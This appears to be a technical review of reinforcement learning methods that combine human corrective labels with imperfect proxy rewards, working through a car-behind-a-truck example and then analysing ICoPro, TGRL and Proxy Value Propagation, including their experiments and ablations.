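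Suppose that in a second state the person wrongly asks for braking, and the proxy correctly scores braking 0.3 below keeping speed. Overruling the person there requires $w$ to be under 0.15, but correcting the proxy behind the truck requires it to be over 0.2, so no weight does both. If the proxy had instead scored braking 0.6 below keeping speed, any weight between 0.2 and 0.3 would have worked. With a global weight, corrections override the proxy only when the gap between its scores is small enough. This is the right rule if the proxy's gaps are small where it is wrong and large where it is right. There is no particular reason to expect that, and the proxy's largest errors may well be the ones a designer most wants people to fix.

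Jiang and colleagues weight the reward and imitation losses equally, and note that unequal weights would make sense if one source seemed likely to be worse. But such weights would reflect each source's average quality, and the choice between $a$ and $b$ depends on which source is wrong in this state.

The weight in a particular state also depends on how often that state appears in the data. Jiang and colleagues draw labels and transitions in separate batches of equal size, so $w$ is the coefficient in the code multiplied by the state's share of the labels and divided by its share of the transitions. A state that accounts for one in 1,000 labels and one in 10,000 transitions has a weight of ten times the coefficient. If labelers later add many labels elsewhere, the weight here falls, even though their judgment about the truck hasn't changed.

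Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, address the choice of weight for agents that learn from a teacher and a reward. Researchers commonly search for a good value separately for every task. Shenfeld and colleagues automate this by training a second policy on reward alone and comparing the two. The teacher's weight is $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$, and $\lambda$ changes according to

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} - \mu\,\big[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\big]$$

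where $J_R$ is the total task reward, $\pi$ the policy that also learns from the teacher, $\pi_R$ the policy that does not, and $\mu$ a step size. If the teacher helps the agent collect more reward, the teacher's weight goes up, and otherwise it goes down.

One of their environments, Tiger Door, shows why departing from the teacher is sensible when the reward is correct. It is a maze with a goal cell and a trap cell that swap places at random. The teacher can see which is which, but the agent has to press a button to find out. Since the teacher never needs the button, an agent that only imitates the teacher never learns to press it, so it reaches the goal in half of the trials.

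Behind the truck, this kind of comparison gives the wrong answer. A car that follows the correction collects 0.6 in proxy reward, while a car trained on reward alone collects 1.0. Each update would raise $\lambda$ by $0.4\mu$ and lower the person's weight, until the car closed in again. The imitation term in TGRL is a cross-entropy penalty added to the reward, so the 0.2 threshold does not carry over, but the direction of the effect does. Shenfeld and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the most task reward, so their comparison, like the Q-filter, can detect a bad teacher but cannot detect errors in the reward.

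A weight can also vary by state. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives imitation a high weight only where the agent can copy the teacher closely, which addresses the problem in Tiger Door. However, an agent may also easily copy a bad habit, so being able to imitate a correction does not show that the correction is right.

### One step upstream

A second earlier, the car could either stay behind the truck, receive no reward for that second and arrive in the state above, or change lanes, which is worth 0.9. With a discount of 0.99 and no correction, the target for staying is 0.99 × 1.0 = 0.99, so the car stays.

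After a successful correction, the highest value in the next state is 0.825. The target for staying drops to 0.99 × 0.825, or about 0.82, and the car changes lanes. The person asked the car to ease off behind the truck, but the car learns to avoid being behind the truck, so it may never ease off as asked.

Avoiding the truck might be a good outcome, but the label contains no evidence for it. The value 0.825 is $(y_a + y_b + C)/2$, the average of the two proxy rewards plus half the margin. If the true value of easing off were 2.0 instead of 0.1, the number passed back would be the same. The person only ranked the two actions, but the Bellman loss uses the resulting number as a measure of how good the state is.

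A correction can have this effect even when it fails to change the car's choice behind the truck. With $w = 0.1$, the car would still close in, but the highest value in that state falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The target for staying is then 0.891, just below the 0.9 for changing lanes. Any weight between about 0.091 and 0.2 changes the earlier decision in this way while leaving the choice behind the truck the same.

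Whether the correction raises or lowers the state's value depends on the margin $C$. Hester and colleagues use $C = 0.8$ and an imitation weight of 1. In this example, those settings would give $Q_a = 0.4$, $Q_b = 1.2$ and a target of about 1.19 for staying, so the state would look better than it did without the correction. In general, a fully enforced correction lowers the state's highest value if $C$ is smaller than the proxy's gap and raises it if $C$ is larger. The margin sets how strictly the agent imitates, but here it also determines whether the agent seeks out or avoids states in which people have corrected it.

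These side effects arise because one Q-function has to represent both the person's ranking and the expected reward. Using a separate critic for each, as Shenfeld and colleagues do, would keep the labels out of the reward estimates.

### When the agent has never tried the corrected action

So far, the data has contained both actions. But the person named $b$ because the car had been doing $a$, so the car may well never have eased off in this state, and the label does not record what would have happened if it had.

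With no data for $b$, the second term of the objective disappears. Nothing then penalizes raising $Q_b$, so any positive weight on the margin loss pushes it up until that loss is zero. Closing in keeps its accurate value of 1.0, and easing off, if its initial value was lower, ends up at 1.05. The target for staying behind the truck becomes 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04. Under the proxy, easing off is worth only 0.6, so this state's estimated value is far too high, and the car will keep entering this state until it has tried $b$ often enough to correct the estimate.

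If the demonstrations show easing off instead, $a$ is the action without data. $Q_b$ stays at its observed 0.6, and the margin loss lowers $Q_a$ to 0.55 if it was higher, as in DQfD. In both cases, only the value of the action without data changes.

| Data in the state | $Q_a$ | $Q_b$ | Target for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions, no correction | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.990 |
| Both actions, $w = 0.1$ | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.891 |
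| Both actions, $w = 0.3$ | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| Only $a$, $w = 0.3$ | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.040 |
| Only $b$, $w = 0.3$ | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.594 |

The cases between these extremes follow from a more general threshold. If $b$ makes up a share $f$ of the transitions in the state, it has the higher value when

$$w > 2f(1-f)\,(y_a - y_b)$$

The threshold is highest at $f = \tfrac12$, where it equals the 0.2 found earlier, so a weight above 0.2 is enough for any mix of data. With a weight of 0.1, easing off has the higher value only until it makes up about 15 percent of the transitions. A correction can therefore seem to work at first, because the agent has little evidence against it, and fail later as that evidence accumulates. The evidence comes from the proxy, so it is wrong if the proxy is wrong about easing off.

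### Noisy labels and biased labels

Suppose now that several people label the state, or one person labels it many times. A share $q$ of the labels name $b$ and the rest name $a$. The imitation term becomes

$$w\big[q\max(0,\,Q_a + C - Q_b) + (1-q)\max(0,\,Q_b + C - Q_a)\big]$$

When the two values are within $C$ of each other, both parts are active and the expression simplifies to

$$w\big[C + (2q-1)(Q_a - Q_b)\big]$$

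Near a tie, the labels therefore push $b$ up and $a$ down with a net weight of $w(2q-1)$, so $b$ wins only if $w(2q-1) > 0.2$. The same factor of $2q-1$ appears in classification. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) study labels that flip with a probability $\rho$ below one half. These flips multiply the difference between the two classes' probabilities by $1 - 2\rho$, which equals $2q - 1$ when $q = 1 - \rho$.

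If seven labels in ten name the right action, the labels lose 60 percent of their effective weight. A majority is still enough for pure imitation, but an agent that also learns from a biased proxy may need more. Here, $w$ would have to exceed 0.5 for the labels to win. At $w = 0.3$, unanimous labels put easing off ahead by 0.825 to 0.775, but with seven in ten the two numbers swap and the car closes in. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't help, because it doesn't change $q$. It only reduces the chance that most labels in a small sample are wrong, which would be about 22 percent with three labels.

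If the person is consistently biased and names the wrong action every time, the labels push the car towards it with their full weight $w$. If only seven labels in ten are wrong, the right action gets $q = 0.3$ and a net weight of $-0.4w$, so the labels favor the wrong action near a tie, and a larger $w$ strengthens this effect. When the proxy also favors the wrong action, no positive weight can put the right one ahead. If every label is wrong in that case, the labels and the proxy agree. Closing in already leads by 0.4, so the margin loss is zero and the problem doesn't show up in the training losses.

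van Rooyen and colleagues propose an "unhinged" loss that is not cut off at zero. Up to scaling and shifting, it is the only convex loss that keeps the same ranking of classifiers under any such noise. In the truck example, the factor $2q-1$ would then apply everywhere and not just near a tie. But this loss never stops pushing. With unanimous labels and $w = 1$ the values would be 0 and 1.6, and the state would pass back an estimate of 1.58. For a classifier, where only the sign of a score counts, one can simply bound the scores. A Q-function has to get the size of its values right, so the cutoff at zero is useful even though it complicates the treatment of noise.

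### What the table leaves out

In a table, a label affects only its own state, whereas a neural network treats similar states similarly. This is why a few labels can be useful, but it also changes which signal wins. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the state behind the truck from nine others with the same proxy targets and equally many transitions, and the person has labeled only one of the ten. The Bellman losses then count ten times and the correction once, so the correction would need a weight of 2, where 0.2 was enough before. If the correction wins, it wins in all ten states, including any where closing in is right.

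Noise can also do more damage when a model is less flexible. According to van Rooyen and colleagues, standard classification losses tolerate symmetric noise if the classifier can be any function of its input, as a table can. For linear classifiers, they cite a constructed dataset on which any amount of this noise makes training with a broad family of common losses produce a classifier no better than random guessing. A deep network is much more flexible than a linear classifier, but it isn't guaranteed to tolerate the noise as a table is.

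The example also holds the data fixed, although the agent's choices determine what it will learn from next. If a car with $w = 0.1$ has never eased off, the correction initially gives easing off ($b$) the higher value, so the car tries it. Once $b$ makes up about 15 percent of the data, closing in has the higher value again, and the share of $b$ then fluctuates around that level. At $w = 0.3$, easing off keeps the higher value, and the car collects little data on anything else. The value of easing off then falls towards the proxy's 0.6, the target for staying behind the truck falls towards 0.59, and the car starts changing lanes instead.

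Once that happens, transitions from the corrected state become rare. Jiang and colleagues train on the transitions from a limited number of recent iterations but keep all the labels, so the correction would gain weight relative to the data as the car stopped visiting the state. After the last of those transitions expires, a table would keep its old values for the state, but a network's values would keep changing as it trained on other states. The margin loss would still hold the values of the two actions 0.05 apart, but no reward data from the state would remain to determine how high either should be.

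## ICoPro: corrective actions and proxy rewards that are both imperfect

Jiang and colleagues designed ICoPro (Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards) for agents whose reward and labels may both be wrong. It keeps DQfD's one-step, n-step and margin losses, but its labels arrive throughout training and concern the agent's own recent behavior. It also adds a training phase that uses only labels, and it generates extra labels for states that no person has corrected.

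### The three phases

ICoPro builds on Rainbow, a deep Q-network that combines several earlier refinements, and it works only with a finite set of actions. Training consists of many iterations, each with three phases.

In the data-collection phase, the agent acts for 5,000 steps in most Atari games and 1,000 on the highway, taking a random action 1 percent of the time. The program then picks short segments at random, each 25 steps long in Atari (under two seconds of play) and 10 steps long on the highway. The labeler corrects the agent's action in at most one state per segment. With 5,000 steps and 20 labels per iteration, 400 iterations produce 8,000 labels for 2 million steps, or one label for every 250 steps.

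The fine-tuning phase ignores rewards. It trains the Q-function on all labels collected so far, using the margin loss with $C = 0.05$, until the highest-valued action matches the label in 98 percent of cases. Because this phase has no Bellman loss, corrections override the proxy reward however strongly the two conflict, but the overall level of the Q-values can drift.

The propagation phase brings the rewards back. Its loss is

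$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{1-step}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{n-step}} + (1-\bar w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}^{\text{labels}} + \bar w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}^{\text{pseudo}}$$

with $\bar w = 0.5$. The last term applies the margin loss to pseudo-labels, which are action labels that the agent's own target network produces. The n-step loss adds up 20 rewards in most environments. On the highway, where a drive lasts at most 50 steps, that is a large part of the drive.

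This phase makes one or two passes over the transitions from the last 64 iterations (100 on the highway). Before each pass, ICoPro copies the Q-function into the target network, which stays fixed until the pass ends. The Bellman targets of the first pass therefore come from the network that has just learned the labels. These targets carry the effects of corrections back to earlier decisions.

In the next iteration the agent acts with its updated values and may try a corrected action for the first time. Until then there is no reward data on that action, so Jiang and colleagues keep the label loss during propagation. When they removed it, results got worse in highway driving and in the two Atari games they tried, whether or not they kept the pseudo-labels.

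### How much one label counts

Each update in the propagation phase draws 128 transitions and 128 labels, although the agent has far more transitions than labels. In most Atari games, a full run ends with 8,000 labels and 64 × 5,000 = 320,000 transitions. (Jiang and colleagues print the number of transitions as 32K, but they define it as the product of those two settings, and their highway figure, 100 × 1,000 = 100K, follows that definition.) Each label is therefore drawn 40 times as often as each transition. With 2,000 labels, the smaller budget in most games, the factor is 160.

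The factor also changes during a run. Each of the first 64 iterations adds 20 labels and 5,000 transitions, so the factor stays at 250. After that, new transitions replace old ones while labels keep accumulating, so the factor falls to 40 by the last iteration. A single label has about six times as much influence early in training as at the end.

Whether a factor of 40 is too much depends on how the network generalizes. If it could treat every state separately, a state with one label and one transition would have an imitation weight of 0.5 × 40 = 20. In the two-action example of the previous section, a weight just over 0.2 was enough to override the proxy, or 0.4 with a second Bellman loss on the same targets. At a weight of 20, a correct label would fix almost any proxy error, but a mistaken label would override the proxy just as easily.

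But suppose the network cannot tell the labeled state from 39 unlabeled ones. The Bellman losses then count 40 times as well, and the label's weight is back at 0.5. If ICoPro sampled labels only as often as transitions, the weight would be 0.0125 and the correction would have almost no effect. Equal batches are therefore a reasonable choice when labels are this sparse, as long as the labels are mostly right. (The thresholds are approximate for ICoPro, which, like Rainbow, learns a distribution of returns and not just their average.)

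*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on robots, also splits each batch equally, drawing half from steps in which a person controlled the robot. The person performed those actions, so each one comes with a reward and a next state. ICoPro's labels come with neither, so drawing them more often adds no evidence about the consequences of the labelled actions.

Like Nair and colleagues, Luo and colleagues worry that a permanent imitation penalty can limit a policy's performance. Their method learns which actions are close to human ones and chooses among them by Q-value alone. This suits their tasks, where the reward is for completing the task, but with a proxy reward the choice among those actions would depend entirely on a signal that may be wrong. ICoPro, at the other extreme, never stops using a label.

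### Pseudo-labels: spreading corrections and preserving mistakes

At least 99 percent of the states in these experiments have no human or simulated label. For each unlabeled state, ICoPro uses the action with the highest value in the target network as a pseudo-label.

Suppose the car is close behind a van, in a state nobody has labeled, and the network values closing in at 10.10 and easing off at 10.00. Fine-tuning on several labels for easing off in similar situations behind trucks also changes the values behind the van, to 10.00 for closing in and 10.03 for easing off. The pseudo-label is now to ease off, with a margin loss of 10.00 + 0.05 − 10.03 = 0.02.

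During propagation, the proxy again raises the value of closing in. Without a pseudo-label, only the labels behind trucks would counter that increase, and they affect this state indirectly. A pseudo-label gives the state its own imitation weight of 0.5, which can keep the value of easing off higher than that of closing in as long as the proxy's preference for closing in is small.

Jiang and colleagues give a second reason for using pseudo-labels. Penalizing departures from the target network's choices keeps the policy from changing too much in one pass, which can make training more stable. They also expect the pseudo-labels to improve as the agent does.

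However, a pseudo-label contains no new information about the task. If the labels behind trucks had not carried over to the van, the highest-valued action would still be closing in, which the car had learned from the proxy in earlier iterations, and the pseudo-label would reinforce that behavior. A wrong human label can also spread, first to similar states through fine-tuning and then into their pseudo-labels. ICoPro has no confidence threshold, so it attaches a pseudo-label whether the best action's value is higher than the next best by 3 or by 0.001.

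A person can still correct such an error by labeling the state later, because the actual label replaces the pseudo-label. However, the program chooses segments at random and doesn't prioritize states where the network's output is uncertain or the two signals conflict. If the labeler makes the same mistake as the proxy, labeling won't correct the pseudo-label.

In three of the hard Atari games, Jiang and colleagues had difficulty reaching the labeler's performance with two passes through the data per iteration, so they used one. Pseudo-labels may have contributed to this difficulty, because the second pass takes them from a network that has just trained on the proxy, which could entrench the proxy's errors. But the version of DQfD they tested had the same difficulty without using pseudo-labels, so they may not be the cause.

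### Simulated labelers and competing methods

In most of the experiments, an earlier Rainbow agent played the labeler's part. For every step of a segment, the program used the labeler's Q-function to calculate

$$Q^L(s,a^L) - Q^L(s,a)$$

which is how much better the labeler's action is than the agent's, in the labeler's own estimate. It then labeled the step with the largest difference. This simulated labeler never passes on a segment and always finds what it considers the costliest mistake, which is more than one can expect of a person.

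Jiang and colleagues compared ICoPro with six other methods:

- Rainbow learns from the proxy reward alone.
- BC-L is behavior cloning with the margin loss, on the labels that ICoPro had collected by the end of its run.
- HGDAgger-L collects labels and fine-tunes in turn, but has no propagation phase.
- DQfD-I combines rewards and labels, but has no separate fine-tuning phase and no pseudo-labels.
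- PVP-I replaces the margin loss with fixed target values of 1 for the labeler's action and −1 for the agent's, and sets all rewards to zero.
- PVP-IR is the same as PVP-I but uses the proxy reward.

Four of these are adaptations, so their results don't show how well the original methods work. HG-DAgger and PVP rely on a person who takes over whenever necessary, and DQfD relies on whole demonstrations, but all the adapted versions receive isolated labels on at most 1 percent of steps. The mismatch was worst for RLIF, which turns interventions into penalties. Its adapted version learned nothing in an additional test, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the sparse labels.

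### Highway: a reward with known errors

The highway simulator let the researchers choose how the reward would be wrong. The road has five lanes and 40 vehicles, and a drive ends after 50 seconds or at a crash. The labeler learned from a reward called PRExp, which favors speed and lane changes. The agent received either that reward or one of four others, along with 1,500 labels over 150,000 steps.

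The simulator adds up the rewards for everything that happens in a step. For all but PR4, it then rescales the sum so that the lowest possible total becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. The last two columns show the result for one second of driving in one lane.

| Proxy | Lane change | High speed | Low speed | Crash | Fast, after scaling | Slow, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRExp | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 | 0.90 | −0.13 |
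| PR1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| PR2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| PR3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PR4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 (not scaled) | 0 (not scaled) |

PR3 and PR4 look identical before scaling, but after scaling PR3 gives the car a point for every second without a crash, while PR4 gives it nothing until something goes wrong. Neither rewards speed. PR1 rewards speed but not lane changes, and it has the kind of flaw described earlier for driving rewards. A car stuck in slow traffic loses half a point per second, up to 25 points over a drive, so it would score better by crashing immediately.

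"High speed" means 21 metres per second or more, and the car's speed ranges from 19 to 30. None of the rewards therefore directly encourages driving much faster than 21. PRExp and PR2 do so indirectly, because they reward lane changes and a faster car can overtake more often.

The labeler crashed in 10 percent of its drives and covered 1,164 metres on average. Jiang and colleagues show the agents' results only as curves, without final figures. They report that ICoPro approached the labeler's performance quickly and steadily under the different proxies, while Rainbow's results were unstable and often ended up worse. This is good evidence that labels can make up for what a reward leaves out, at least when they come from a consistent source that accounts for the missing part.

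The comparison of the combined methods is less favorable to ICoPro's new components. All the methods that used labels came about equally close to the labeler's speed and lane-change rate. On crashes and distance, ICoPro did clearly better than HGDAgger-L and both versions of PVP, but about the same as DQfD-I. Removing either the fine-tuning phase or the pseudo-labels also made little difference. So in the environment that tests misspecification most directly, most of the benefit seems to come from combining the margin loss with the Bellman losses, which DQfD already did.

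A second simulated labeler drove more slowly and kept to the right. It crashed in 2 percent of its drives and covered 1,099 metres. Jiang and colleagues paired it with a new set of five proxies and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on one driving style.

In both cases, though, the labeler's behavior is also the standard of success. These runs test a biased reward with a labeler who is right by definition, including in the drives that end in a crash. (When the agent trains on PRExp, the reward isn't biased either, and the averages over all five proxies include those runs.)

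### Atari: mostly a test of learning speed

The Atari experiments measure performance by the actual game score. The proxy reward reduces every change in that score to 1, 0 or −1, much like the reward clipping in earlier deep Q-networks. In Hero, rescuing a miner earns 1,000 points and shooting a creature earns 50, but the proxy gives 1 for either.

The labelers were trained on this same clipped reward, so they had no information about the reward sizes that clipping removes. Their main advantage over the agent was longer training: 4.6 million steps against 2 million in Seaquest, and 10 million against 500,000 in Boxing. The experiments therefore mainly measure how quickly an agent can learn from labels what it would have learned from the same reward with more training. They provide little evidence that ICoPro can correct a wrong reward.

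The results on learning speed are strong. The table gives mean scores with the larger label budget, which is 2,000 labels in Boxing, 16,000 in Hero and 8,000 elsewhere.

| Method | Seaquest | Boxing | Battlezone | Frostbite | Alien | Hero | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 1,072 | 66.1 | 24,485 | 5,648 | 2,909 | 26,866 | 3,540 |
| Rainbow | 707 | 2.0 | 17,058 | 2,766 | 1,320 | 19,414 | 1,774 |
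| BC-L | 758 | 21.4 | 16,020 | 3,410 | 2,360 | 14,289 | 2,877 |
| HGDAgger-L | 790 | 25.0 | 16,573 | 3,207 | 2,067 | 13,259 | 3,052 |
| PVP-I | 636 | 7.8 | 15,183 | 1,535 | 597 | 8,503 | 1,686 |
| PVP-IR | 771 | 13.4 | 17,378 | 1,665 | 799 | 7,729 | 920 |
| DQfD-I | 1,155 | 41.7 | 18,445 | 4,176 | 2,080 | 17,814 | 2,734 |
| ICoPro without fine-tuning | 1,234 | 51.8 | 19,367 | 4,713 | 2,224 | 8,398 | 2,634 |
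| ICoPro without pseudo-labels | 1,214 | 48.2 | 18,112 | 3,874 | 1,835 | 17,805 | 2,580 |
| ICoPro | 1,275 | 61.5 | 20,030 | 4,818 | 2,360 | 23,344 | 3,188 |

Among the learning agents, ICoPro has the highest mean in six of the seven games. In Alien it is level with BC-L, so adding the reward to those labels did not visibly help there. Its lead over DQfD-I ranges from about 9 percent in Battlezone to nearly 50 percent in Boxing. In Pong, which is easier for all the methods, ICoPro reached the labeler's score with 375 labels and 375,000 steps. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with ActionImitation, an earlier method for learning from advice, which needed 10,000 labels and 3 million steps according to its own paper.

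The two PVP versions usually did worst, and adding the proxy reward made PVP worse in Hero and Ms. Pac-Man. Jiang and colleagues blame PVP's fixed targets of 1 and −1, which may not fit the values a given reward produces.

Jiang and colleagues consider an agent to match its labeler if the agent's mean score is within one standard deviation of the labeler's mean. ICoPro meets this criterion in every game except Hero. The criterion is rather loose when a labeler's scores vary a lot. For example, ICoPro passes in Battlezone with a mean 18 percent below the labeler's, but fails in Hero at 13 percent below.

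ICoPro did worse on Hero with the smaller budget of 8,000 labels, averaging 17,863 points, less than the 19,414 that Rainbow got without any labels. Runs vary enough that this difference may be chance, but the labels at least didn't help. Even with 16,000 labels, every other method that used them scored below Rainbow. Poor advice is an unlikely explanation, since the Hero labeler was much better than Rainbow. The game is long and has 18 actions, so scattered labels may rarely add up to a complete strategy but still interfere with the one the agent is learning from rewards.

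With fewer labels, ICoPro usually kept its lead over the other methods, but in Battlezone an ablation without fine-tuning averaged 21,253 points, compared with 19,969 for the full method. The same ablation scored lower with four times as many labels, which suggests that its lead was due to chance. Each ablation had only three runs, and ICoPro had five. Fine-tuning mattered much more in Boxing, where removing it cut the score from 61.4 to 19.4 with 500 labels, and in Hero, where removing it more than halved the score with 16,000 labels.

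Removing the pseudo-labels lowered the mean score in all seven games with both budgets. This is the best evidence that the pseudo-labels help, but the ablation also raises the weight on the actual labels from 0.5 to 1. Some of the drop could come from that higher weight, particularly if it disturbs the values more. A run that removed the pseudo-labels but kept the other weight at 0.5 would separate the two explanations.

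### Faulty labels

To simulate noisy labels, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the labeler's actions with random ones in highway driving, Boxing and Seaquest. ICoPro's performance held up while less than 25 percent of the labels were random. With 50 percent, it still did significantly better than a labeler acting with the same randomness. Such a labeler is probably easy to beat, because a driver who picks half of all actions at random will soon get into trouble, whereas an agent that learns from those labels doesn't have to repeat the mistakes.

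Random errors are also easier to overcome when there are many actions, because the errors are spread across more wrong answers. If half the labels are chosen uniformly at random, the right action on the highway gets 60 percent of the labels and each of the other four gets 10 percent. With Seaquest's 18 actions, the right one gets about 53 percent and each of the others gets about 3 percent. The network can benefit from this only by pooling labels from similar states, since it seldom receives two labels for the same state.

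Fine-tuning counteracts this pooling. If a quarter of the highway labels are random, about a fifth of all the labels are wrong, yet fine-tuning continues until the network reproduces 98 percent of the labels, so it must learn most of the errors too. The reasonably stable results suggest that the propagation phase undoes much of the damage, although Jiang and colleagues don't measure this separately.

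On the highway, they repeated the test with each of the five proxies, and ICoPro handled the noise under all of them. Four of the proxies are biased, so those runs combine a biased reward with noisy labels and are their closest controlled test of the situation ICoPro is meant for. But the simulated labeler's corrections still came at the right moments, and its errors had no consistent direction.

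People are inconsistent about when to intervene as well as which action to choose. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A third of a second is less than one decision step in the highway task but about five of the 25 steps in an Atari segment. Labelers who can pause a recording should be more consistent than operators reacting to a moving robot, but the random-label test doesn't include timing errors.

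Weaker labelers are a harder test because they make mistakes about both where and how to correct, and tend to repeat them. Jiang and colleagues used worse-performing agents as labelers in Pong, Boxing and Seaquest. The agents trained with ICoPro often outperformed their labelers. In Pong, for example, a labeler that scored around −15 produced an agent that scored above 10. In some Boxing and Seaquest runs, two labelers of clearly different quality led to similar results.

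In Pong, the reward can correct a bad labeler. Points in the game are already 1 and −1, so clipping doesn't change them. The proxy reward is therefore the same as the score, and only the labeler is wrong. The result doesn't show what would happen if the reward were also flawed and the labeler's advice encouraged the same mistake.

In these runs, more labels from weak labelers tended to make the agent worse. Jiang and colleagues state this as a general tendency in their 2024 preprint but only as a possibility in the conference version. The extra labels probably do harm by giving bad advice in more of the game's states, which leaves fewer states where the reward alone guides the agent. Pseudo-labels could add to this by spreading the same advice further. The cause cannot be a larger total weight on imitation, because every update draws 128 labels whatever the budget.

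### Labels from people

Jiang and colleagues also tested ICoPro with human labelers on the highway task, Pong and Seaquest, using fewer than 500 labels for each. The labelers read instructions and watched an example video but didn't have to play first. An interface showed them each segment and its individual states, and they could leave a segment uncorrected if they were satisfied with it.

| Task and measure | ICoPro | Cloning the same labels |
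|---|---|---|
| Highway, average speed | 29.02 | 27.90 |
| Highway, drives with a crash | 22% | 41% |
| Pong, score | 7.83 | −11.26 |
| Seaquest, divers rescued | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Adding the rewards made the labels more useful in all three tasks. In Pong, the improvement is large enough to change the outcome of the game. But Jiang and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and they measure variation over 50 test episodes, not over labelers or repeated training. The results show that the method can work with a person's labels, but not how much the outcome depends on who provides them.

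On the highway, the agent trained with PR4, which only penalizes crashes. The instructions asked the labelers to make the car drive as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where they could. The car learned from the labels to drive close to its top speed, which PR4 alone gives it no reason to do. But the penalty only partly prevented crashes, and the car crashed more than twice as often as the first simulated labeler, which drove about 5 metres per second slower.

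The size of the penalty may have contributed. Under PR4, raising the chance of a crash by 10 percentage points lowers an action's value by at most 0.1. Labels that favor speed could easily outweigh that, given how often ICoPro samples them. A larger crash penalty would be the obvious thing to try, but the user study used only one reward per task.

Seaquest is a clearer example of people adding something the reward lacks. Labelers were told that the agent should rescue divers as well as shoot fish, and Jiang and colleagues note that the proxy never rewarded rescues correctly. After 100,000 steps, the agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game. The simulated labeler, which had trained on the proxy for 4.6 million steps, rescued 1.9. In Pong, they describe an improvement in style. The agent learned to hit the ball with more of the paddle, as a person would, instead of with its corner. They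 illustrate this with a single sequence of play.

The people who gave these labels presumably made mistakes, so the user study may come closest to combining two biased signals. But Jiang and colleagues didn't check the labels against an independent standard. They don't yet have a theory of when the two signals help each other, and they base their hypothesis that the two signals are wrong in different states on how well the trained agents performed. Testing that hypothesis would require a record of where each signal was wrong. Researchers could produce one in the highway simulator by writing a fuller reward, training a reference driver on it, and comparing that driver's choice in each state with both the label and the proxy's preferred action.

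## Proxy Value Propagation: fixed values for human and agent actions

One way to deal with an unreliable reward function is to do without it, as Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. They first presented their method, PVP, at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. A person watches the agent and takes over whenever they dislike what it is doing, and the agent learns only from these interventions. The "proxy value" is a Q-value that stands in for the person's preference, not a proxy reward.

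At every step of a takeover, the program records two actions: the human's action $a^h$, which the car carries out, and the action $a^n$ that the agent would have chosen. The proxy value loss pushes the first towards a Q-value of 1 and the second towards −1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PV} = \big(Q(s,a^h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a^n) + 1\big)^2$$

The second loss is the usual one-step Bellman loss with the reward set to zero. It covers all transitions, whoever was driving:

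$$\mathcal{L}_{TD} = \big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

PVP minimizes the sum of the two losses. A Q-function that is zero everywhere would make the Bellman loss zero, so only the takeovers provide information about which actions are good.

### Following one takeover

Suppose a car is closing in on a truck. The agent's action is to keep the car's speed, which its value function scores at 0.5. The driver takes over and brakes, which the value function scores at 0.2. The proxy value loss is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.5 + 1)² = 2.89. Minimizing this loss alone would move the value of braking to 1 and the value of keeping speed to −1.

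Because the car braked, the Bellman loss also applies to braking. If the best action in the next state has a value of 0.7, the target for braking is 0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 0.69. If the two losses have equal weights, the value of braking settles halfway between this target and its label of 1, at about 0.85. Keeping speed has no Bellman target because the car didn't do it, so its value goes to −1.

The target for the step before the takeover is then 0.99 × 0.85 ≈ 0.84, and for the action ten steps before the takeover it is 0.77. These are high values for driving towards a truck. The maximum in the Bellman target picks out the human's action and ignores the −1, so the agent learns what to do behind the truck but not to stay away from it. (For continuous actions, PVP builds on an actor-critic method called TD3, in which the actor's choice replaces the maximum. There the earlier steps look bad until the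 actor has learned to brake.)

Peng and colleagues explain why a seemingly simpler scheme, giving a reward of 1 for human actions and −1 for rejected ones, doesn't work. A Bellman target requires the next state, and nobody knows what state the rejected action would have led to. Only the reward of 1 for each step under human control is left, and the agent can collect it by driving badly enough that the person always takes over. In a preliminary experiment, an agent trained this way learned nothing useful.

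### Why fixed values conflict with a reward

The margin loss constrains only the difference between Q-values, so it is satisfied if braking has a value of 12.0 and keeping speed 11.0. The proxy value loss also constrains the values themselves, with targets of 1 for braking and −1 for keeping speed, so its loss for the same pair is 11² + 12² = 265. These fixed targets do no harm as long as the labels are the only source of value, because 1 is then the highest value an action should have.

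With a reward, that is no longer true. Suppose the driver brakes and the Bellman target for braking, which now includes a reward, is 20.6. The label is 1, so with equal weights the value ends up at 10.8. The label was meant to favor braking, but it has lowered the value of braking by almost half. If the car has also changed lanes in this state on other drives, and learned a value of 19 for that, it will now change lanes instead of braking.

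The conflict is worse when a labeler corrects recordings afterwards, as in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. There the agent's own action is the one with a reward and a next state. If its Bellman target is 20 and its label −1, it settles at 9.5, while the corrective action has only its label and stays at 1. The agent therefore prefers the action that the labeler rejected. If the labels count $w$ times as much as the Bellman loss, this happens whenever the target exceeds $1 + 2w$. (As in the earlier two-action example, the calculation assumes a table of Q-values.)

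Jiang and colleagues blame essentially this conflict for PVP's weak results in their tests, but it can't explain why the version without rewards also did poorly. Sparse labels may be the main problem there, since people controlled the car for 6 to 37 percent of steps in PVP's own driving experiments.

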